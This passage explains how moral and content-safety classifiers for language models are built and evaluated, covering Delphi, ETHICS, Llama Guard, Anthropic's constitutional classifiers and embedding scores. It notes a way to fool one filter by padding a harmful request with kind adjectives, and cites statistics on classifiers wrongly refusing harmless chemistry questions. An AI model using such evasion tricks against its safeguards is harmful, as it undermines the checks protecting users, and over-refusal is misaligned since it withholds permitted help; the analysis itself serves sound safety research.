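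Their results also show how much a score can depend on the choice of examples. On a subset of 819 sentences with usable pictures, BERT scored only 72.9% from the text alone, and a model that used both text and picture scored 76.8%. The size of the training set cannot explain BERT's drop, because it had 655 training sentences here and had reached 90.8% in 2019 with only slightly more. The subset leaves out strips from before 2001, whose sentences may be easier to classify.

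Al Nahian and colleagues report that their model does poorly on sentences that contain both a good act and a bad one. In one example, a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke his camera and says he is sorry. Breaking the camera is bad and admitting it is good, but the sentence has only one label.

*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) used the classifier to fine-tune a language model, and *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used it to influence which actions an agent chooses during a task. Frazier and colleagues had warned that someone could swap the two labels and get a classifier that favours Goofus.

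### Fine-tuning on ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four models from the BERT family on the ETHICS list. RoBERTa-large has the same design as BERT-large, but its makers trained it on about ten times as much text. ALBERT-xxlarge uses a design that needs less memory. The researchers also tried GPT-3, a much larger language model, by putting a few labelled examples in its prompt without changing its weights. These are the scores for commonsense morality:

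| Model | Test set | Hard test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Averaged word vectors | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3, examples in the prompt | 73.3% | 66.0% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% |

The "averaged word vectors" model represents a scenario by the average of its words' embeddings. It represents "I forgave the man who robbed me" and "I robbed the man who forgave me" identically, because they contain the same words. It scores more than 20 points below BERT-base on the ordinary test set, even though its embeddings were trained on 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. The gap shows that a classifier needs more than a list of good and bad words, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of fine-tuning over fixed embeddings, because BERT takes word order into account even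 before fine-tuning.

To build the hard test set, Hendrycks and colleagues trained small versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 80% of the candidate scenarios and measured their loss on the remaining 20%. They repeated this five times with different splits and kept the scenarios with the highest average loss. This removes scenarios that a program can get right from superficial cues, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in bad scenarios. But it also selects for whatever is difficult for BERT-like models, including any scenarios with mistaken labels. BERT-base's score of 48.7% on the hard set therefore doesn't mean that it would do no better than chance on ordinary new cases. The selection may also favour GPT-3, which had the best score on the hard set, because its mistakes are less likely to match those of the two small models.

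Training also works with comparisons instead of verdicts. The well-being task used pairs of scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness. The model gives each scenario a score U, and the loss for a pair is −ln σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where s₁ is the more pleasant scenario and σ is the logistic function. This is the same cross-entropy loss as before, with the difference between the two scores in place of z.

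The fine-tuned RoBERTa-large ranked about 80% of the pairs in the ordinary test set correctly, but some of its scores make no sense. It gave 15.2 to winning $100,000 and 14.9 to winning $101,000, which implies a 57% probability that the smaller prize is more pleasant. "My cup is half full" scored 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" scored −1.7. The death of everyone on Earth scored higher than the narrator's severe car accident. Training penalizes the model only for misranking the pairs on the list, so it can rank most of them correctly without a consistent scale.

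*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) found that DeBERTa, a newer model, did better than BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on every ETHICS task except the one on well-being. The paper also took classifiers trained on ETHICS tasks based on particular moral theories and tested them on commonsense morality. These classifiers beat random guessing without training on any commonsense labels, but their accuracy was fairly low. Some of what a classifier learns from one list therefore carries over to another, but not enough to replace labels for the new task.

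### How Delphi was trained

Delphi's training had three stages. The first produced T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion weights. In the second, other researchers trained T5-11B further on questions that require common sense and named the result UNICORN. In the third, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned UNICORN on the Norm Bank. They started from UNICORN because moral judgements often depend on facts about how the world works. For example, someone who doesn't know that electricity is dangerous cannot see what is wrong with asking a child to touch a socket with a coin.

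T5 writes text, so Delphi does not need a separate logistic layer. Delphi writes its answer one small piece at a time, calculating a probability for every piece in its vocabulary at each step. The listed answer consists of a label, such as "negative", and a phrase, such as "it's rude". The loss is the sum of −ln p over the pieces of that answer, where p is the probability Delphi gave to each piece. Fine-tuning took about 72 hours on Google's specialized chips, with 16 entries in each training step and about four passes through the list.

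The best-known result is that Delphi was right on 92.8% of entries held back from training. To get this figure, Jiang and colleagues asked three new crowdworkers whether each of Delphi's answers to 1,000 test entries was plausible, and went with the majority. This is an easier test than comparing Delphi's answers with judgements that people made on their own, because someone might accept both "it's okay" and "it's rude" as plausible answers about ignoring a phone call. However, the researchers also scored Delphi automatically against the existing labels, and the version trained on the full list reached 93.2%, so the easier test doesn't seem to have inflated the result much.

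### What Delphi's results suggest about lists

Jiang and colleagues trained further versions of Delphi on parts of the Norm Bank to find out which features of the list mattered. A version trained on 0.1% of the training entries, fewer than 1,700, reached 86.9% accuracy. Using all the training entries raised accuracy to 93.2%, roughly halving the error rate.

UNICORN can learn a lot from a few labels because it can already represent most of the distinctions it needs, such as the one between helping a friend and robbing one. The first thousand or so labels mainly teach it which distinctions matter for the verdict and how to phrase the answer, and the rest presumably help with rarer cases. This suggests starting a new list small and adding entries where the classifier fails. But the test entries came from the same sources and templates as the training entries, so the result doesn't show that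 1,700 labels would be enough for actions of a different kind. The comic-trained models' trouble with *Plotto* suggests that they might not be enough.

A classifier's accuracy depends on the kind of entries in its training set as well as the number. "Speaking" is a simple action, while "speaking loudly in a library" is a composed one, because it adds details that can change the verdict. A version of Delphi trained only on simple actions was 87.1% accurate. Another version, trained on a mixture of simple and composed actions, was 89.7% accurate and so made about a fifth fewer errors, even though its training set was one-seventh the size.

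A classifier needs composed entries to learn which details matter. But part of the mixed training set's advantage may come from the test set, which it probably resembled more closely because the Norm Bank contains many composed actions. Either way, another thousand labels would probably be more useful for variations in circumstances than for more bare verbs.

The researchers also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple actions. Delphi's accuracy on these was 16.1 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. When an added detail made people's judgement better or worse, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction. When the size of the change also had to match, agreement fell to 74.5%. Their published examples include these:

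| Action | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Throwing a ball | It's okay |
| Throwing a metal ball | It's dangerous |
| Throwing a meat ball | It's rude |

"Save" and "please" both sound positive, so Delphi cannot be judging the bear examples correctly just by counting positive words. The evidence is still limited, since 259 situations written by Delphi's own developers are a small sample of the ways details can combine. Delphi also makes mistakes that people rarely would on unusual combinations, such as genocide that creates jobs. The researchers built a hybrid version with written rules partly for this reason.

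Training on one large list can also reduce the number of labels needed for a new task. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi on just 100 examples from each ETHICS task and compared it with T5-11B and UNICORN after the same training. Delphi was more accurate on every task, by 2.5% to 100.9% in relative terms. It had already trained on the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, but not on the long ones or the other four tasks. With 100 examples from each of two hate speech collections, it also beat the best alternative by 4 to 6 points. But earlier training does not make up for a lack of labels. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, the much smaller DeBERTa, fine-tuned on all the ETHICS training data, did better than Delphi with 100 examples per task on every task except well-being.

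### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

A second label, naming the principle that an action follows or breaks, can teach a classifier reasons as well as verdicts. Al Nahian and colleagues added such labels to their comic, using 27 values such as "be responsible" and "be compliant". They first asked crowdworkers to choose the values, but the workers often disagreed, and often more than one value fitted an action. They then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, choose two values for each picture and its caption. Reviewers checked 100 examples and agreed with at least one of the two values in 93% of them and with both in 61%.

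BERT learned these labels much less well than the verdicts. Even when the input included whether the action was good or bad, BERT named the main value only 52.9% of the time, and one of the two listed values 74.8% of the time. People disagree more about the reasons than about the verdicts, so a list of reasons is also harder to make.

A fixed set of values also cannot express a conflict between two considerations. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms*, address this with ClarityEthic, a system that writes one norm in favour of an action and another against it. For a woman who stays silent about a crime, it produces "It is bad to be a snitch" in favour of her silence and "It is good to speak up against crimes" against it, and its final judgement is against her silence.

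ClarityEthic consists of three copies of T5-large, which has 770 million weights and is a smaller relative of Delphi's base model. One copy scores the action, one writes a rationale for or against it, and one condenses a rationale into a norm. The researchers trained them mainly on the paired actions in *Moral Stories*. The stories contain no rationales, so the researchers used ChatGPT to write the rationales.

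The scoring model learns from each action in three forms: on its own, together with the norm, and together with the rationale. Its loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for the three. The two writing models go through an additional stage called contrastive learning, which takes three actions at a time. Two of them, such as lying to a friend and being honest with a friend, fall under the same norm. The third falls under a different one. The system generates a norm for each action and converts it into an embedding, and the loss is

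L = max(d₁ − d₂ + α, 0)

where d₁ is the distance between the embeddings for the two related actions, d₂ is the distance from one of them to the unrelated action, and α is a margin of about 0.3. If d₁ is 0.5 and d₂ is 0.6, the loss is 0.2, and training pulls the related norms together and pushes the unrelated one away. Once d₂ reaches 0.8, the loss is zero. This teaches the system that lying and being honest raise the same issue even though they deserve opposite verdicts.

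On *Moral Stories*, ClarityEthic's verdicts were correct 83.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for T5-large trained on actions and verdicts alone. Adding only the norms or only the rationales gave about 82%. The gain is modest, and T5-large's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across five runs. On three of the ETHICS tasks, the improvement was larger, from 70.5% to 76.1%. Several language models from 2023 and 2024, prompted without fine-tuning, scored between 72.5% and 80.1% on *Moral Stories*.

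ClarityEthic's explanations are less informative than they seem, because they have no effect on its verdicts. The scoring model receives only the action, and the other two models write the norms and rationales separately. When Sun and colleagues also gave the scoring model the generated norms, its accuracy on *Moral Stories* fell slightly, to 82.7%. With the generated rationales, it fell to 78.0%. On ETHICS, the norms lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 65.9%. The researchers suggest that the model had become too dependent on particular patterns of wording.

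Training a classifier on reasons can therefore improve it even when it performs better without them at the time it judges an action. A norm shown beside a verdict, such as "It is good to speak up against crimes", is a plausible argument for the verdict from a different model, though a user might reasonably assume that the norm led to the verdict. The norm can still help the user decide whether to accept the verdict, especially because the system also presents the argument for the other side.

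### Screening an agent's actions

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) shows that a classifier trained on a list can also restrict what an agent does, using 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. In expert solutions to these games, 17.2% of the rewarded actions are immoral according to the paper's annotations. The agent estimates a value Q for each possible action from the points it expects to earn, and tends to choose actions with high values. Before it chooses, a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on ETHICS scores each action as a short sentence, such as "I take the lamp." If the immorality score is above a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from Q, which in effect bans the action. Average harm to others per game session, weighted by severity, fell by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, and it fell in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 64%,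 which doesn't match these averages.) The agent's progress hardly changed, but it had earned less than 4% of the available points without the classifier, so the result may not apply to agents that can finish a game. Subtracting an amount proportional to the score, with no threshold, did worse on both harm and progress, because small errors in the scores then affected every choice. The classifier also saw only the action and not the situation, so it couldn't tell whose lamp the agent was taking. Replacing the classifier with the annotations reduced harm to 0.13 with almost the same progress, so most of the remaining harm came from actions the classifier had failed to flag.

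## Turning written rules into a classifier

Some lists name kinds of action instead of single actions. "Do not kill" covers poisoning a well, pushing someone off a bridge and many acts that nobody has thought to write down. "No instructions for making weapons" covers any number of texts. These rules come without examples to train a classifier on. A developer can have a language model write examples of each kind and train a classifier on those, give a language model the rules each time it judges a text, or combine the rules with a classifier that has already learned from single actions.

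### Generating examples from the rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, developed text classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the list of rules a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons lists forbidden categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The classifiers judge users' requests and Claude's replies, so they label texts rather than actions.

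A language model with no refusal training writes requests under every heading, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals, because a refusal filed under a forbidden heading would be harmless text labeled harmful. Programs then translate and paraphrase the examples to vary the wording. The researchers add ordinary harmless texts from contractors and fine-tune Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, on the whole collection.

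Each generated text takes its label from the instructions used to write it, much as the workers for *Moral Stories* wrote actions to fit a label chosen in advance. Developers who notice a gap can therefore add a heading and generate thousands of labeled examples without recruiting annotators. But if the model misinterprets a heading, it can mislabel a whole batch in the same way, whereas independent annotators' mistakes partly cancel out. Generated requests may also differ from what real users type.

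Sharma and colleagues got the best results when they built their classifier from a version of Haiku with no safety training. They suspect that a model already trained to be harmless may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, even though their list forbids only content about chemical weapons.

### Why the list must name what is permitted

Suppose every chemistry text in a training set is about nerve gas and every permitted text is about cooking or sport. A classifier can fit these labels perfectly by flagging all chemistry, and it will then block a student who asks how acids react. To prevent this, the list has to include permitted topics similar to each forbidden one, such as classroom chemistry alongside nerve gas.

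Anthropic's permitted headings include harmless chemistry, such as how soap and batteries work, and harmless requests on other subjects. Others are harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as creating a fake ID. Several headings, including "Purification of natural gas", "Scaling up production of agriculture" and "Increasing concentration when working", share words with the forbidden ones, so a classifier trained on them cannot rely on words like "purification" alone.

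Adding examples from the permitted headings improved the detection of forbidden material by more than 40%, even though the training set already contained ordinary harmless texts. Developers set the threshold for flagging a request so that the classifier wrongly flags only a small share of harmless ones, and the permitted examples probably let them lower it. If the classifier gives the student's question about acids a 0.8 probability of being harmful, the threshold must be above 0.8, and a forbidden request that scores 0.7 gets through. If better training lowers the question's score to 0.1, the developers can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the forbidden request.

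Leaving out any one of the three groups of permitted headings made the classifiers worse. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also generated "benign" examples with a separate automated process, but left out the examples because these were so similar to the forbidden headings that the labels became unreliable. They had more success with a feedback loop, in which they looked for harmless subjects that the classifier tended to block, added those subjects to the permitted list and trained again.

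### Wrongly refused requests and running costs

An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a usable product. With a longer permitted list, new thresholds and other changes, the later classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude.

The rate was much higher than average among people who ask about chemistry. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from public chatbot logs, Claude itself refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused in general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that a lack of chemical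 knowledge was part of the problem.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor. It judges each reply together with the request, since the same reply can mean different things after different questions. Its first stage is a linear probe, which is the logistic regression from the previous section applied to the numbers inside Claude as it writes. Claude has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their scores:

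z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

The probe has to produce a score after every token (a word or word fragment), so that the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. But each label in the training set applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations may start identically and only one turn harmful, and the ordinary cross-entropy loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the loss at each position t by a weight:

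wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the 16 tokens ending at position t, and the sum runs over all positions in the text. If a harmful text had only two positions, with scores of −3 for the opening and 3 for the ending, their weights would be about 0.25% and 99.75%. The penalty for scoring the opening as harmless is then almost zero. In a harmless text, any position with a high score gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

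The 2026 paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe plus classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the final design. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where the older design refused only 0.073%, making the drop about a third. Two of the designs that used more computation also refused less than the final one. The clearer gain is in efficiency, as Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%. The company also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries,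 but the paper counts all flagged traffic, including any requests the system correctly flagged.

### Reading the rules at the time of judgement

A classifier trained on generated examples has the rules built into its weights, so changing a rule means generating new examples and training again. Developers can avoid this by putting the rules in the model's input, next to the text it has to judge.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early model of this kind, built by Meta and also called Llama Guard. The model's input contains numbered categories of forbidden content, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the numbers of any categories violated. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is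 safe, but the answer violates the rule against criminal planning.

A model fine-tuned for this task could ignore the rules and memorize which texts are usually unsafe. To discourage that, Inan and colleagues varied the rules during training. Sometimes they removed categories that an example did not violate and kept its label. At other times they removed every category it did violate and changed its label to "safe". The model has to learn, for example, to label a suggestion to steal a tiger "safe" when the list has no rule against crime.

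They had 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and used three quarters of them for training. Their measure of success combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are forbidden, with recall, the share of forbidden texts that the model flags. Plotting one against the other at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on users' prompts from its own collection. On a test set that OpenAI had labelled under different categories, it got these scores:

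| Rules in the input | Score |
|---|---|
| Meta's categories | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| OpenAI's categories, with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples of each | 0.872 |

OpenAI's own classifier scored 0.856, so Llama Guard adapted well to someone else's test set. But replacing one company's rules with the other's changed the score by only 0.01, probably because the two sets of rules mostly agree. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well Llama Guard would follow an unusual rule. Inan and colleagues also warn that they fine-tuned it only on English text and that their examples, which include only 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm, may not cover the whole policy.

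In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that write out their reasoning about a policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model got 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. This measure is strict because errors add up across policies. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. On two public test sets with a single verdict per text, the models scored about 83% and 80% on F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

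The general-purpose models that OpenAI adapted into gpt-oss-safeguard scored only about 32% on the strict test, so applying a written policy is partly a skill that a model can learn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes how OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding consistent judgements on policy-labelling tasks. This approach still relies on judged examples, but the model can apply what it learns from them to new rules.

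A developer with enough labels may still do better with ordinary training. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Haiku classifiers did better than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with instructions and 32 examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a model that reads the policy when developers have too few examples to train on, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when speed matters less than a good explanation. But the model's explanations need checking because they can include invented content that does not match the policy.

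Reading the rules every time is also expensive. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) estimates the cost of sorting chatbots' refusals into categories. A logistic classifier on top of an embedding model cost about half a cent per 1,000 verdicts, while GPT-4o with a long prompt of instructions and examples cost about $10. The classifier and the best language model each agreed with the majority of human labellers only about 52% of the time. Prices have changed since then, but a model still has to process a long policy with each text. OpenAI keeps the cost down by using small classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. A developer could also train a fast model on a slow model's verdicts, much as Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the outputs of a larger classifier.

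### Combining rules with a trained classifier

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi-Hybrid, a version of Delphi with written rules. It uses ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that most thoughtful people already use. The principles cover killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving, among other things.

For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's own verdict is neutral. Delphi-Hybrid does not stop there. It uses GPT-3 to paraphrase the phrase and a parser to split it into parts, then runs Delphi on each version. To apply Gert's principles, it uses another language model, COMET, to generate likely causes and effects of the event, and counts the morally significant words in them. One rule, for example, makes a killing neutral if these words point more strongly to protecting life than to killing. The system collects the following verdicts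 on the genocide example:

| Source | What it judges or applies | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Mass genocide for greater good | Neutral | 3 |
| Delphi | Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good | Negative | 3 |
| Delphi | Mass genocide in the name of the greater good | Negative | 3 |
| Delphi | Mass genocide | Negative | 1 |
| Delphi | Achieve a greater good | Positive | 1 |
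| Rules | Do not kill (two versions) | Negative | 1 each |
| Rules | Moral impartiality (two versions) | Negative | 1 each |
| Rules | Moral valency, roughly whether the event has good or bad associations (two versions) | Negative | 1 each |

These verdicts become the points of a graph, and a line joins any two that conflict, such as different verdicts on two paraphrases. The system then decides which verdicts to keep by solving a MAX-SAT problem. MAX-SAT is short for "maximum satisfiability", which means satisfying as many conditions as possible when they cannot all hold. Delphi-Hybrid maximizes

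Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

The variable xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. Each conflicting pair of verdicts i and j has a variable xᵢⱼ, which can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two. Keeping a verdict therefore adds its weight to the score, and resolving a conflict adds one point.

Suppose, for example, that the neutral verdict conflicts with the two paraphrases and with both versions of "do not kill", and that there are no other conflicts. The weights add up to 17, so keeping everything scores 17. Dropping the neutral verdict loses 3 points and resolves four conflicts, for a total of 18. Dropping the two "do not kill" verdicts loses 2 points and resolves two conflicts, for a total of 17. The system therefore drops the neutral verdict and takes a majority vote among the rest. Nine are negative and one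 is positive, so the final verdict is negative.

With only three conflicts, keeping the neutral verdict would have scored the same as dropping it. The weights therefore make Delphi's judgement of the whole phrase fairly hard to overrule. In this example, though, a majority vote over all eleven verdicts would also have been negative, so the search for consistency doesn't change the outcome. The correction comes mainly from judging the phrase in several ways.

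Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi-Hybrid on morally charged questions from Delphi's public website that were difficult for Delphi. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on these but fell by 2.0% on ordinary Norm Bank entries. At those rates, Delphi-Hybrid gives more correct verdicts overall than Delphi only if more than about 35% of its questions resemble the difficult ones. A developer might still accept lower overall accuracy, since approving of genocide is a worse mistake than misjudging a breach of etiquette.

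Developers can also trace a verdict to the rules and judgements behind it, and can change a rule without retraining Delphi. Neither is possible with a classifier trained only on single actions. Delphi-Hybrid still needs such a classifier, though, and it runs several other models for every question. The written rules also depend on those models, because "do not kill" has no effect if COMET fails to connect an event with killing.

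### Company policy and morality

Gert's principles are meant to describe morality, although Jiang and colleagues say that using them does not mean endorsing them. The rules for Llama Guard and Anthropic's classifiers are instead content policies, which record what a company allows its products to output.

A classifier's policy can forbid things that aren't immoral and permit things that are. Under Llama Guard's policy, any reply to someone who expresses an intent to harm themselves is inappropriate unless it links to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. A friend who sent the same reply would hardly have done something immoral. Anthropic's list for chemical weapons includes creating a Ponzi scheme among its "harmless" examples, because the classifier's only task is to detect chemical weapons. If someone used it as a general moral classifier, it would treat fraud as harmless.

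Companies also change their policies for practical reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could serve both research and weapons. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them later. Such changes can allow a question that was previously blocked, even if no one has changed their mind about whether it is wrong to ask.

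## Scoring actions by their position in an embedding space

Researchers developed embedding scores to avoid most of the work of producing labelled lists or written rules. The method assumes that people's moral opinions about an action affect which words they use around it. If so, the action's embedding already reflects those opinions, and a developer only has to find the direction in the embedding space that corresponds to approval.

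Each method in this section chooses a direction, which is a vector d, and gives an action with embedding u the score

u · d

The score is positive if u points broadly the same way as d and negative if it points broadly the other way. A linear layer does almost the same calculation, but training adjusts its weights to fit labels. Here d comes from lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, from the answers "yes" and "no", or from the differences among a few dozen verbs.

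### The word association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure attitudes that people can't or won't report. It times how quickly people sort words into categories. People tend to be faster, for example, when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the test to word embeddings, with cosine similarity in place of speed. The score of a word w is

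s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over pleasant words a) − (mean of cos(w, b) over unpleasant words b)

If "hug" had an average similarity of 0.20 to the pleasant words and 0.09 to the unpleasant ones, it would score 0.11.

In the original 2019 version of *The Moral Choice Machine*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues used this test to look for good and bad actions. They scored about 20,000 verbs in an embedding that Google had trained on news articles, then kept the 50 highest-scoring verbs as "dos" and the 50 lowest as "don'ts".

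Many of the results make sense. The dos include "thank", "welcome" and "comfort", and the don'ts include "murder", "slander" and "torture". But "brunch", "sightsee" and "twinkle" are also dos, and "brunch" scores higher than "cheer". The don'ts also include "rot", "misdeal" (to deal cards wrongly), "suppurate" (to ooze pus) and "exculpate" (to clear someone of blame). "Exculpate" is presumably a don't because it appears in reports of crimes.

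The word sets explain much of this. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) lists them in full. The 46 pleasant words include "honest" and "loyal", but also "rainbow", "diamond" and "vacation". The 55 unpleasant words include "murder" and "abuse", but also "cancer", "accident" and "poverty". A verb can therefore score well because it appears in the same kind of text as "vacation". Eleven of the dos and six of the don'ts are also in the word sets, which strengthens their scores because a word's similarity to itself is 1.

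Jentzsch and colleagues checked their lists against AFINN, a dictionary that rates the emotional tone of words from −5 to 5. With missing words counted as zero, the dos averaged 1.12 and the don'ts −0.90. This confirms that the method separates positive words from negative ones, but the comparison can't show whether it separates right from wrong, because AFINN rates only emotional tone.

### The Moral Choice Machine

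A score for the verb "kill" cannot distinguish killing time from killing people. To score whole phrases, Jentzsch and colleagues turned each action into a question, such as "Should I kill time?", and compared it with a positive and a negative answer. They used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that converts a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. With q for the question, a for "Yes, I should" and b for "No, I should not", the score is

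cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

When all the vectors have length 1, this equals q · (a − b), so the direction runs from "no" to "yes".

The wording of the question affects the result because an action can be allowed without being polite, so the researchers combined the scores from ten questions, including "Is it okay to …?", "Is it polite to …?" and "Is it exemplary to …?".

On the 100 verbs from the word association test, the method gave the dos an average score of −0.007 and the don'ts an average of −0.369, which puts the threshold near −0.2. A developer who set it at zero would probably reject about half of the dos. Finding the right threshold requires some actions whose status is already known, so the method still needs some labels.

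The 2020 journal version of *The Moral Choice Machine* puts the dividing line at about −0.02, which does not fit the averages it reports, probably because the scale changed. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski and colleagues give averages for the same encoder that are about a tenth as large, −0.001 and −0.037. The 2019 figures therefore seem to be sums over the ten questions, while −0.02 is right for averages. The phrase scores below use the smaller scale.

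The sentence scores correlated with the word scores at 0.73, but almost all of the correlation comes from the gap between the two lists. The published averages and standard deviations imply that a variable recording only which list a verb came from would correlate with the sentence scores at about 0.72. Both embeddings separate the good verbs from the bad ones, but the correlation is little evidence that they rank the bad verbs in the same order. "Rot" (−0.551) scored lower than "murder" (−0.515). No people took part in this test, so it provides no direct evidence about human judgement.

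On phrases, the method gets many comparisons right. It ranks killing time above killing mosquitos, and killing mosquitos above killing people. But comparisons between unrelated actions often go wrong, as these scores from *BERT has a Moral Compass* show:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Greet my friend | 0.035 |
| Have fun | 0.025 |
| Travel to Germany | 0.021 |
| Kill people | −0.047 |
| Pursue the truth | −0.048 |
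| Eat meat | −0.049 |
| Trust a machine | −0.058 |
| Harm people | −0.058 |

These scores rank pursuing the truth slightly below killing people. The 2020 version of *The Moral Choice Machine* also lists "torture prisoners" among the 25 most positive actions, and gives negative scores to both eating meat and being vegetarian. The paper acknowledges that ranking unrelated actions is questionable, and suggests fine-tuning the model on labelled moral scores.

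They also found that they could fool the method by adding pleasant adjectives:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Harm good people | −0.035 |
| Harm good and nice people | −0.026 |
| Harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.021 |
| Harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | +0.019 |

Three kind adjectives describing the people harmed bring the action almost to the dividing line, and seven put it well on the side of the dos, even though harming good people is at least as bad as harming people in general. The researchers' main experiments used a version of the encoder that begins by averaging the word vectors, so several kind words can outweigh one "harm". That may not be the whole explanation, since a more sophisticated version gave only slightly different moral scores in those experiments. Someone could get a harmful request past such a filter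 by adding complimentary words.

### Principal component analysis

The Moral Choice Machine's direction depends on which answers the researchers choose. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead computes a direction from the actions themselves, by finding the line along which their embeddings vary most.

Suppose four verbs have embeddings of two numbers each. PCA first subtracts the average of the four vectors from each of them, which leaves these:

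- hug: (2, 1)
- greet: (1, 2)
- steal: (−1, −2)
- kill: (−2, −1)

On graph paper, these points form a long, thin cloud running from the bottom left to the top right. For any direction m of length 1, the product u · m gives a point's position along that direction. PCA looks for the m that spreads the points out most, which means making this sum as large as possible:

Σ (uᵢ · m)²

Here m = (0.71, 0.71), which is called the first principal component. Hugging and greeting are both at 2.12 on this line, and stealing and killing are both at −2.12. The squares of these positions add up to 18, while the squares of all the original numbers add up to 20, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. The second component must be at right angles to the first and accounts for the other 10%. It groups hugging with stealing and greeting with killing, which has no obvious meaning.

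The line can then score new actions. If "bully a classmate" has the vector (−1, −1.5) after the same subtraction, its score is about −1.77, on the same side as stealing.

PCA uses no labels, so it does not identify which end of the line is good. When Schramowski and colleagues first tried it in 2019, "welcome" scored −7.9, and they treated negative scores as good. PCA also finds a moral line only if the difference between good and bad is the largest difference among the chosen verbs. With a list of cooking and travelling verbs, the first component would probably separate the two groups.

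### The moral direction

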